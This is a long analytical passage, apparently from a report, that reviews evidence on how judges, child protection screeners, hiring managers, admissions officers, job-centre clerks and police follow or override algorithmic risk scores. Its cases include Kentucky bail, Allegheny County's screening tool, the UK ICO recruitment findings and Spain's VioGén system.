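This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it does not explain the whole effect, because pilots, radiologists and experienced staff from banks and personnel departments also followed bad advice. They too knew that nobody would come to harm, so the studies of professionals are better evidence against the objection about skill than against the one about stakes.

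Researchers can't ethically plant errors in the files of real patients or defendants, but they can study the errors that automated systems already make. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They had a duty to check the readings, and their decisions had real consequences. Their record was still much better than that of most participants in the experiments.

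A 2012 review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, which pooled medical studies, also found a moderate effect: wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The increase is relative, so a doctor who would have been wrong in 20 of 100 cases without the advice would be wrong in about 25 with it.

Stronger incentives may also do less than expected to stop people following wrong advice. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had 2,784 participants check AI-generated suggestions in a data-annotation task. Paying for good performance had no consistent effect, though a bonus for annotating data is very different from a judge's responsibility for someone's liberty. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more wrong suggestions than those who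 viewed it favourably. Requiring people to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made them accept more errors.

Experiments may also underestimate the problem because frequent errors can make participants suspicious. The aid failed on 12% of events in the flight simulator, the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and half of the doctors' cases in Pakistan had planted errors. A reviewer whose tool is wrong once in 50 cases might go days without seeing an error she can recognise, and might naturally stop looking.

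The objection is weakest where the reviewers are beginners, and agencies assign some reviews to less experienced staff. The results for inexperienced radiologists may be a fair guide to how a newly hired screener would respond to a wrong score, but they probably overstate how often a veteran judge would follow one.

### Accuracy lost on the same cases

Only a few of these experiments measured how people performed on the same cases with wrong advice and with no advice. The table gives the share of correct responses in each. The figures for the breast-screening readers are medians, and a correct response for the aneurysm readers means rating as unremarkable a scan that the aid falsely flagged. The table omits the mammogram study and the trial in Pakistan because they compared wrong advice with correct advice, and the hiring experiments because they measured whom participants favoured.

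| Study | Participants | Aid's error | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | No prompt | 97% | 59% | 38 |
| Eye-tracking study reviewed by Sánchez | Breast-screening readers | Missed cancer | 71% | 39% | 32 |
| Aneurysm study | Inexperienced readers | False alarm | 63% | 23% | 40 |
| Aneurysm study | Moderately experienced readers | False alarm | 60% | 47% | 13 |
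| Aneurysm study | Very experienced readers | False alarm | 63% | 63% | 0 |

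## How judges and child protection workers use risk scores

Researchers who study real court and child protection decisions seldom know which scores were wrong, so most measure whether decisions moved towards the score once officials could see it. Few measure whether officials were right when they departed from the score, which matters more for a commitment to having humans decide. Nearly all the research on courts examines whether officials follow scores, and the best evidence on departures comes from child protection.

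### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

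The scores' effect on judges' decisions faded as the scores became routine, whereas growing dependence should have strengthened it. But the fading doesn't show that judges were using the scores well. A judge who stops following a score might be correcting its errors or returning to bad habits, and release rates don't show which.

Judges may also have responded to the advice attached to the score instead of the prediction. The economist Alex Albright separated the two using Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the predictions judges received stayed the same but the recommendations changed. A lenient recommendation made judges more likely to set lenient terms, although it contained no new information about the defendant's risk.

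A desire for protection from blame is a likelier explanation for that effect than trust in the computer's accuracy. This protection attracted the surveyed Canadian judges and lawyers to risk scores, and a judge might want it even after reading the whole file.

Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac wrote that judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants. If half of a state's judges followed 95% of recommendations and the other half followed 45%, the average would be an unremarkable 70%, but defendants before the first group would get almost no independent review.

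### Sentencing in Virginia and Maryland

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved. The 2019 version of the paper reported longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores. These changes can offset each other. If a judge adds six months to one sentence and takes six months off another, the total time served stays the same.

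As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted whether judges were more lenient than the recommendations, and Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern suggests that judges had aims other than preventing reoffending. Such aims could justify leniency towards a young defendant, but they don't justify the racial difference.

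A study from Maryland offers some evidence of how judges react to mistaken recommendations, because the people who worked out recommended sentences there sometimes made errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports the study's main result, that judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

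Those errors did not involve software, so the study provides little evidence about trust in machines. It shows that experienced judges with full authority to depart from a recommendation can catch errors in one direction and miss errors in the other. An overall agreement rate would hide this difference by averaging the two.

### The trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, which computes its scores from nine factors, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the study as the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. It covered 1,891 cases, and the court received the assessment in only some of them. The court could choose a signature bond (which requires no payment up front), a small cash bond or a large cash bond.

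When the assessment was available, decisions matched its recommendation 70% of the time. Rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group, either overall or within any gender or race.

The 70% agreement rate is weaker evidence that judges follow the assessment than it appears. If the assessment recommends a signature bond for 80% of defendants, and a judge who never sees it also gives signature bonds to 80%, with choices unrelated to the recommendations, the two will still agree in 68% of cases (64% where both are lenient and 4% where both are strict). Measuring influence requires comparing agreement in the treated cases with agreement in the control cases, where the judge didn't see the recommendation.

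The null result has limits too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably powered, with the main outcomes occurring in nearly 30% of cases. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of less than about four percentage points would still have been indistinguishable from chance. A later analysis found that the assessment misclassified more defendants than judges did, so following it closely might not have reduced a judge's errors. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together* that the trial evaluated only one judge. The trial is good evidence that the tool did not substantially change that judge's decisions, but Kentucky's experience suggests that another judge could have responded quite differently.

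### Allegheny County's approval rule

In 2014, Allegheny County selected a team led from Auckland University of Technology to develop the Family Screening Tool it later introduced, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The tool covers referrals that Pennsylvania calls general protective services. According to the county, state law allows it to either investigate or dismiss these referrals, so the screener can choose between the two.

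De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the original version, which used two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of a further report. Both models scored every child on the referral from 1 to 20, with each score covering an equal share of cases, ranked by predicted risk. The screener saw only the highest of these scores.

If any child in a referral had a placement score of 18 or more, the software labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still choose not to investigate, but she needed her supervisor's approval. The label did not depend on the other model's score, which was for a further report. If the boy whose teacher phoned the county had scored 14 for placement and 19 for a further report, the screener would have seen a 19 with no label and could have closed the case without asking anyone.

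The rule also made wrongly high scores harder to correct than wrongly low ones. A screener who thought a low score was wrong could order an investigation on her own authority, but if she thought a high placement score was wrong, she had to persuade someone else. That may be sensible, given how serious a missed case can be, but it means families with wrongly high scores depend on two people being willing to act. The families can't easily challenge the scores themselves because, according to the Associated Press, they and their lawyers aren't allowed to know them.

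### The fault that produced wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that its software had miscalculated some scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros for certain counts and yes-or-no facts, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Mismatches also arose for a more ordinary reason, which is that people's roles in a case can change, for example when staff identify a different perpetrator. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some fell on the wrong side of the threshold for a mandatory screen-in.

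De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores screeners saw. Suppose two families both had a displayed score of 10, but the second should have had a 16. A screener who relied only on the displayed score would be equally likely to investigate either family. If she is more likely to investigate the second, she must be responding to something else.

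Child protection screeners changed their decisions after the risk-scoring tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which examined the same fault in the displayed scores, likewise found that screeners were more likely to investigate when the score was too low.

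This is some of the strongest evidence that requiring a human decision can limit a score's effect. Nobody had planted the errors, and staff corrected for them during ordinary work. They could do so because they had the information from the call and direct access to the county's records. The zeros had corrupted the calculation, but the screener could still find the family's history in those records.

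For the same reason, the result may not extend to other kinds of error. If a caseworker had recorded a past investigation under the wrong family's name, the screener and the software would have relied on the same false record. The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have produced, so it doesn't establish that the investigated children were in more danger. The recalculated score is still a reasonable guide to the danger they faced.

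The screeners may not have noticed any errors. Someone who always reads the family's history and gives it weight will automatically make up for its absence from the score. The result is equally good for the family but less reassuring for the agency, because a screener who corrects a score without noticing that it was wrong will not report the fault, and the county may go on producing wrong scores.

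A later analysis of the same fault found a small automation bias in decisions on referrals that needed a supervisor's approval to screen out. This is compatible with the first result, since staff can correct some wrong scores and still follow others too closely. It also fits the incentives, because a screener who doubts a mandatory label has to spend time explaining her doubts to a supervisor and may decide that an unnecessary investigation is less trouble.

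### Experience and race

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* also compared screeners with different amounts of experience. Senior staff investigated more often than junior and temporary staff when referrals had the same characteristics and displayed scores. Less experienced workers' decisions tracked the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had screened calls before the tool existed. Cheng, one of the study's researchers, concludes that agencies with high staff turnover should look for ways to preserve what experienced workers know.

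Following the score more closely is not necessarily worse. Beginners may be right to rely on it, and veterans' extra investigations may include many that families didn't need. But the veterans learned to judge referrals without a score, and once they have all retired, nobody in the office will have that experience.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied racial disparities in Allegheny County, using four years of decisions and interviews with screeners. They estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose referrals led to an investigation, compared with 9 points under the screeners' actual decisions. In the interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for things they thought the tool got wrong.

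Other evaluations compared screeners' decisions with and without the tool, whereas Cheng's team compared the decisions of screeners using the tool with those the algorithm would have made alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction and found that it neither significantly reduced nor increased disparities between Black and white children. Grimon and Mills cite a 2024 evaluation by Rittenhouse and colleagues that found a reduction. These findings seem to conflict with those of Cheng's team, but both could be true, because screeners could reduce the algorithm's disparity by overriding it in some cases, even as the tool reduces the disparity in their own decisions.

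In bail decisions, by contrast, discretion has widened the racial gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research in which the racial gap in incarceration grew after courts introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In child protection, a smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions are better, because screeners could narrow it by missing more children in danger. To rule that out, researchers need to know what happened to the children afterwards.

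### Trials that followed the children

Grimon and Mills obtained that information from hospital records. In their randomised trial (sample size 4,681), teams of about five child protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The same pool of about 170 workers handled families with and without scores. No score automatically triggered an investigation, and workers didn't have to open the tool, but they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

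Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed in better health, without investigating more families overall.

Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score prompted workers to look for information that the model lacked. Notes from team discussions suggest that workers with the tool paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The improvement came mainly from complicated referrals, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

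A high score may also indicate great risk without showing that another visit would help. Suppose one family has a score of 19 because of a long history, and a caseworker already sees them weekly. Another has a score of 11, but the mother has just moved in with a man police have arrested for violence. Investigating the second family might prevent more harm. If one looked only at how often workers' decisions matched the score, workers who made such choices would seem to be disregarding it.

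Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, and that forcing investigations above a threshold would not have helped. These estimates are less certain than the main result because the law prevented the researchers from testing automatic decisions directly. Workers with the tool also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable rise in harm, but this finding is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The study belongs to a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who also led the tool's development. However, the researchers registered the trial in advance and took their main outcome from hospital data, not from the agency's own decisions.

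Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a 14-month randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

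That reduction is encouraging, but later reports are a weaker measure than injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported, so the placements themselves could explain some of the fall. The reduction also does not show whether each placement was justified. Together, the trials show that decisions can improve both when workers follow high scores and when they do not.

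### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. A random subset of the reports went to teams with access to a risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a view before looking up the score.

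When the score matched the workers' view, they noted the match and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. When it disagreed, workers looked for reasons why it might be wrong and usually kept their decision. This resembles selective adherence, although the workers were protecting a judgement about one family rather than a stereotype about a group.

Some of their reasons were good. The tool used 460 predictors but nothing from the current report, so the score could not reflect a new injury or a parent who had recently stopped taking medication. Workers also dismissed high scores because a family was already in contact with social workers. Other reasons were mistaken. Several workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

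Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team that was unsure about a complicated case found an 8 unhelpful. The screen also showed the chance of foster care placement at each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and only 35% for a score of 20. But the workers discussed only the score out of 20, which made an 8 seem closer to a middling risk than it was.

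In all the transcripts, the researchers found two cases where a high score changed the decision, both times towards doing more. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, the allegation was of sexual abuse, and a score of 20 led workers to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. In one other discussion, workers had decided to close a case but worried that a supervisor might overturn the decision "because of the score".

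Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between the scores and the decisions, and treat this as confirmation that scores rarely changed workers' minds. The transcripts are better evidence for that conclusion, because there were too few cases to rule out that the odds of investigation were about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Even a strong association could have arisen without the scores influencing workers, because the workers and the model both used the family's history.

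The results come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. The recordings came from a larger trial, in which workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The order of events may also have mattered, because a team that has already stated its view has a reason to defend it, whereas the workers in Grimon and Mills's trial could use the score while they were still discussing the family.

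### How much the lack of over-reliance shows

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They cite the null result in Dane County, frequent overrides and the score's declining influence in Virginia. Evidence from child protection gives some support to the finding of modest effects. Using data from 121 counties in eight states, Eiermann (2024) found that confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by only about 1% when agencies adopted predictive tools for investigations.

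A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, included in the review, found an effect that is harder to call "modest". They pooled 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio for incarceration of 0.63. In a court that jailed 40% of defendants, that would mean a fall to about 30%. But more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall evidence as weak. The review itself is not systematic, covers mostly American courts and includes only a few tools.

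Its conclusion about over-reliance goes further than the evidence. A judge might override 30% of recommendations because she disagrees with their severity, yet accept every recommendation mistakenly based on another person's criminal record. Few of the studies could have detected that she was missing those errors.

| Setting | Evidence on following | Evidence on whether departures were right |
|---|---|---|
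| Kentucky bail | Change in releases over time | None |
| Virginia sentencing | Change in sentences by score | Indirect, from reoffending, though judges had other aims |
| Maryland sentencing | Response to miscalculated recommendations | Direct, since the errors were known |
| Dane County bail | Agreement with the recommendation | Indirect, from error rates with and without the score |
| Allegheny County's fault | Response to right and wrong scores | Direct, measured against the recalculated score |
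| Grimon and Mills's trial | Use of the tool and investigations by score | Indirect, from children's injuries |
| Northampton County | Placements and services by score | Indirect, from later reports |
| Douglas County meetings | Decisions that changed after workers saw the score | None, only the workers' reasons |

The two studies of known errors both found that officials corrected some of them. Both also found a weakness, which involved mistakenly lenient recommendations in Maryland and the approval rule in Allegheny County. Officials did better than most laboratory experiments would suggest, but this doesn't mean they avoided over-reliance.

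The officials in these studies also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They were trained to make the decision, and most had been making it before they began using scores. They had other evidence, such as the call, the case file or the defendant's charges. In Douglas County, they spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and discussed it with colleagues. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues had less time but also overrode the algorithm often.

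Judges' standing may explain some of that confidence. A judge can reject a recommendation without asking a manager, and her authority doesn't depend on the tool. Eiermann and colleagues note that caseworkers tend to have shorter careers and a weaker position in their institutions. Even so, caseworkers in Douglas County kept to their own decisions. The score was advisory under the rules there, and supervisors did not routinely push back. A caseworker whose manager questions every disagreement with the score has the same formal right to decide, but much more reason to agree with it.

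## How reviewers use scores in high-volume screening

*Key findings*, part of a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 graduate and apprentice roles. If the company spent about 12 minutes on each application, as the child protection teams in Douglas County did on each report, the review would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Employers buy scoring software because they don't have time to read that many applications, so they also have little time to check the scores.

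### Recruitment in the UK

The UK's ICO published its report on automated decision-making in recruitment on 31 March 2026 (Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*, 2026). More than 30 employers volunteered evidence between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the executive summary, *Recruitment rewired*. They mostly used software early in the process, before anyone had met the candidates, to score CVs, written answers, video interviews or performance in psychometric games.

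Most of these employers said the software only supported decisions. Hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected people for the next stage by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, who received only token human review or none.

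One of the ICO's case studies concerns a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she looks at the greens first, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated because she gave them no real consideration, even though she clicked the button herself.

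A hiring manager who relies on a screening tool can look independent to anyone who checks only part of her work. Suppose the tool rates 1,000 candidates and marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. She reads all the green applications and rejects 40 of them, so she overrides 40% of the tool's favourable ratings. But she doesn't read the reds, so if 30 of them would have been good hires, she misses all 30. An auditor's conclusion about whether she or the tool makes the decisions would therefore depend on whether the sample came from the greens or the reds.

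The ICO has good evidence of what managers did, but little evidence of what difference it made. It stresses that its findings came from voluntary conversations, not an audit or investigation, and it does not say how many of the employers rejected people at a glance. It also did not examine outcomes. If nearly all the red ratings were right, spending five minutes on each of the 600 would take a manager 50 hours and change almost nothing. Employers did report that candidates performed better in the final stages and that new staff stayed longer. But those reports cover only people who got through, so they can't show how many good candidates the software turned away.

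Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident about their procedures than most, so there is little reason to think that others do better. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Those employers knew that they were automating, but most of the employers in the ICO's sample believed that they weren't, so they had not put in place the legal safeguards that automated decisions require. This is close to the loss of protection that Wagner feared from nominal reviewers, though many of the employers did have ordinary procedures for candidates to contest a rejection.

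A rejected candidate needs a reason to suspect a mistake before using such a procedure. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to tell candidates how the tools used their data. Many employers also hadn't fully assessed whether their results were biased, although a few checked regularly. If a tool wrongly gave red ratings to one group more often than another, most of these employers would have had no good way of finding out, because their managers didn't look at rejected candidates and their statistics didn't include them.

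### A randomised test in college admissions

The regulator could not observe what a manager would have decided about the same candidate with a different score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a different score at a highly selective US university that considered 19,545 applications in its regular 2022 admissions round. Like many others, the university had made admissions tests optional during the pandemic, while applications were rising. It wanted a score to help its admissions officers decide where to focus.

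The researchers trained two models to predict admission from the university's past decisions, one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly chose which of the two scores officers saw for each applicant, and the officers didn't know which model had produced it. Either score was defensible because the university could reasonably have used either model, whereas deliberately showing officers a worse score than an applicant deserved would have been unethical.

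Take an applicant who gets a 7 from one model and a 4 from the other. If the officers lean on the score, applicants like her should get in more often when the 7 is on the screen. Lee and colleagues call the average difference "algorithmic sensitivity" and define it as

sensitivity = E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)],

where *Y* is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, *H* is the higher of her two scores, *L* is the lower, and E means the average over all applicants whose scores differ. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. But because chance chose the score, the applicants whose higher score appeared were otherwise similar to those whose lower score appeared, and the difference between the two groups' admission rates estimates the average effect. The definition doesn't require anyone to know which applicants deserved a place, which is useful in a field where people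 disagree about that.

| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% |

The overall difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. For instance, where Model 1 scored an applicant three points higher than Model 2, showing the higher score went with a lower chance of admission. Applicants who received a 9 or a 10 from at least one model also showed no benefit from a higher score.

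Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point, and therefore any substantial sensitivity to the score. One point would be trivial in a procedure that approves half of all cases, but this university admitted only about 4% of the applicants in question. At the top of the confidence interval, the higher score would have raised their chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers were not simply copying the score, but it can't exclude the possibility that chance differences in the score mattered a good deal to some applicants.

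In the same study, admission rates rose steadily with the score that officers saw. Applicants with high scores would have been admitted more often even if officers hadn't seen the scores, because both models had learned to predict this office's decisions. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the scores were "consequential inputs", though the researchers take it as a sign that they were. Anyone who had only compared scores with decisions would have seen a strong relationship and might have blamed automation bias, even though swapping the scores at random made little difference.

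Several things could explain why the officers resisted the score when the regulator's hiring managers apparently did not. The officers were experienced and read essays and recommendation letters, and the models had no access to the letters. The university presented the score as a rough signal and never used it as a threshold. Lee and colleagues did not vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which mattered. They also can't tell whether officers paid the score little attention or relied on it while ignoring small differences. Every applicant had a score, so the experiment does not measure the effect of having a score at all.

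The same paper cites a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State University, where advisers had to choose which students to help. The trial's researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. Evidently, people with large caseloads can still use their own knowledge if they have relevant knowledge and their employer expects them to use it.

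### Profiling at Polish job centres

Clerks in Poland's job centres had much less support for disagreeing with a score. In 2014 the government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, explains that the score used 24 facts about each person. Eight of them, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk had to match each answer to an option on a list. The question about the person's main obstacle to finding a job had 22 options.

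People in the first profile could find work relatively quickly and needed little help. Those in the second could apply for the widest range of support. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic disease or addiction, and in practice the job centres offered them little. In January 2018, HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reported that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

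The software let clerks accept or refuse its result. AlgorithmWatch reports early statistics showing that they changed it in just under one case in 100. The main reason was a lack of time to think a case through, but clerks also feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

An override rate of 1% would be reasonable if the profiles were almost always right. But if the system put 5% of people in the wrong profile, clerks could have corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. This suggests that many clerks approved results they didn't value, rather than accepting them because they found them convincing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a profile can be accurate and still be useless to an office that can't fund the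 help it calls for.

The override rate may also understate how much the clerks decided. A clerk who thought somebody belonged in the second profile could have picked a different obstacle from the list of 22 and then accepted the computer's answer, which would have looked like agreement. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied widely with local office culture. In many areas clerks effectively left the final decision to the computer. Elsewhere staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and they may sometimes have adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The 1% figure shows that clerks rarely used the refuse button, but nobody seems to have counted how often each of these practices occurred, so it is unclear how many clerks used their judgement earlier.

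The unemployed people being profiled had no right to learn how the system had reached its result, to challenge it or to ask for a human decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded large numbers of unemployed people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, where a clerk's correction would have helped most.

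Poland's system for profiling unemployed people ended because of a legal challenge, not because of the clerks' poor record as reviewers. The country's human rights commissioner brought a complaint, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on it in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (6 June 2018). According to AlgorithmWatch, the main objection was that the government had decided what data the tool could use, when parliament should have done so by statute. After the ruling, the government moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

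### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to identify women at risk of another attack by a violent partner or former partner. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), an officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers, and the software produces a rating from no risk to extreme risk. Women with high ratings get regular patrols near their homes, access to a shelter and police monitoring of the abuser's movements, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries a New York Times investigation. Women with low ratings get less, which frees police time for the cases that seem most urgent.

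Officers can change the rating, but according to one widely quoted figure, they keep it in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* treats this as one of its most concerning findings and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Eticas, which investigates the ethical effects of technology, had offered the Spanish ministry a free internal audit. When nothing came of the offer, it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation in 2021.

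AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study, which makes it older than its use suggests. The government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of how officers behave today.

Even for 2014, it can't support Eticas's conclusion, because it doesn't show how many wrong ratings the officers corrected. Data on what later happened to the women could help to settle that, but The Star reported in 2024 that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm. The Interior Ministry defended VioGén and said the government had been the first to criticise itself when mistakes occurred.

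The psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, thinks officers agree with the tool because they have learned that it works. He told ABC News in Australia that officers who have used it for a long time tend to trust its results, and that it greatly reduces the bias in professionals' subjective judgements.

However, officers can't easily learn from experience whether low ratings are accurate. If an officer handles 50 women with low ratings in a year, five of them might have been underrated and face a 20% chance of another attack, while the other 45 face a 1% chance. On average he would see between one and two attacks, and he may well see none. Four of the five underrated women will probably not be attacked again, and their cases will look to him like further proof that low ratings are right, so he could become very confident in the tool without a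 good test of it.

According to text from the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the rating less often when they felt overworked. This is more revealing than the 95%. If officers overrode ratings only when the ratings were wrong, their workload should make little difference, since there is no obvious reason for the software to be more accurate when they are busy. Unless busy stations happened to get easier cases, the link suggests that officers skipped checks. The strength of the link is unclear, and the auditors caution that their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

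A woman who thinks the software has underestimated her danger could in principle persuade the officer to change the rating, but she would first have to know about it. According to Eticas, only 35% of the women in the audit knew their risk score, and the victims the New York Times interviewed rarely knew that an algorithm had played any part in their case.

### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

In compliance work, reviewers usually see only cases the software has flagged. A bank's system might raise an alert when a customer makes several cash deposits just below a reporting limit, and an analyst then decides whether to close the alert or investigate.

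In alert screening, a high override rate can result from careless review. Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 alerts a month, 50 of which concern real money laundering. If she reads every file and judges them all correctly, she overrides the software in 95% of cases. If she closes all 1,000 unread, she overrides it in 100% and is right 95% of the time, but misses all 50 real cases. A recruiter in a hurry tends to follow the score, but an analyst in a hurry may override it, because most alerts are false and closing one is less work than investigating it.

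Many systems also attach a risk score to each alert, which can lead the analyst to defer to the system again. Without much thought, she might investigate every alert that scores above 90 and close every one below 30. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that fraud examiners in US federal agencies may rely too heavily on an AI tool's risk score or be drawn to patterns of fraud they already know. He considers these predictable features of decisions under pressure and says agencies should use pilots and audits to find out how examiners actually use the tools.

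The warning is sensible, but it does not show how often an agency's examiners accept a wrong score. Figures from other fields are a poor substitute. Clerks in Poland gave nearly everybody the profile the computer suggested, and an examiner who accepted fraud alerts as readily would accuse many innocent people.

### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

Software can also influence a reviewer without giving a score or recommending anything. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Its guidance says employers in this field must refer to it any worker they have dismissed or removed after harm or a risk of harm. Since 2026, the caseworkers who first look at these referrals have had an AI-written summary of the evidence.

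*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the DBS's record of its AI tool, published in October on the government's register of algorithms. The tool summarises the documents in a referral and cites a source for each point. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens the case. According to the record, the tool makes no automated decisions, and caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before".

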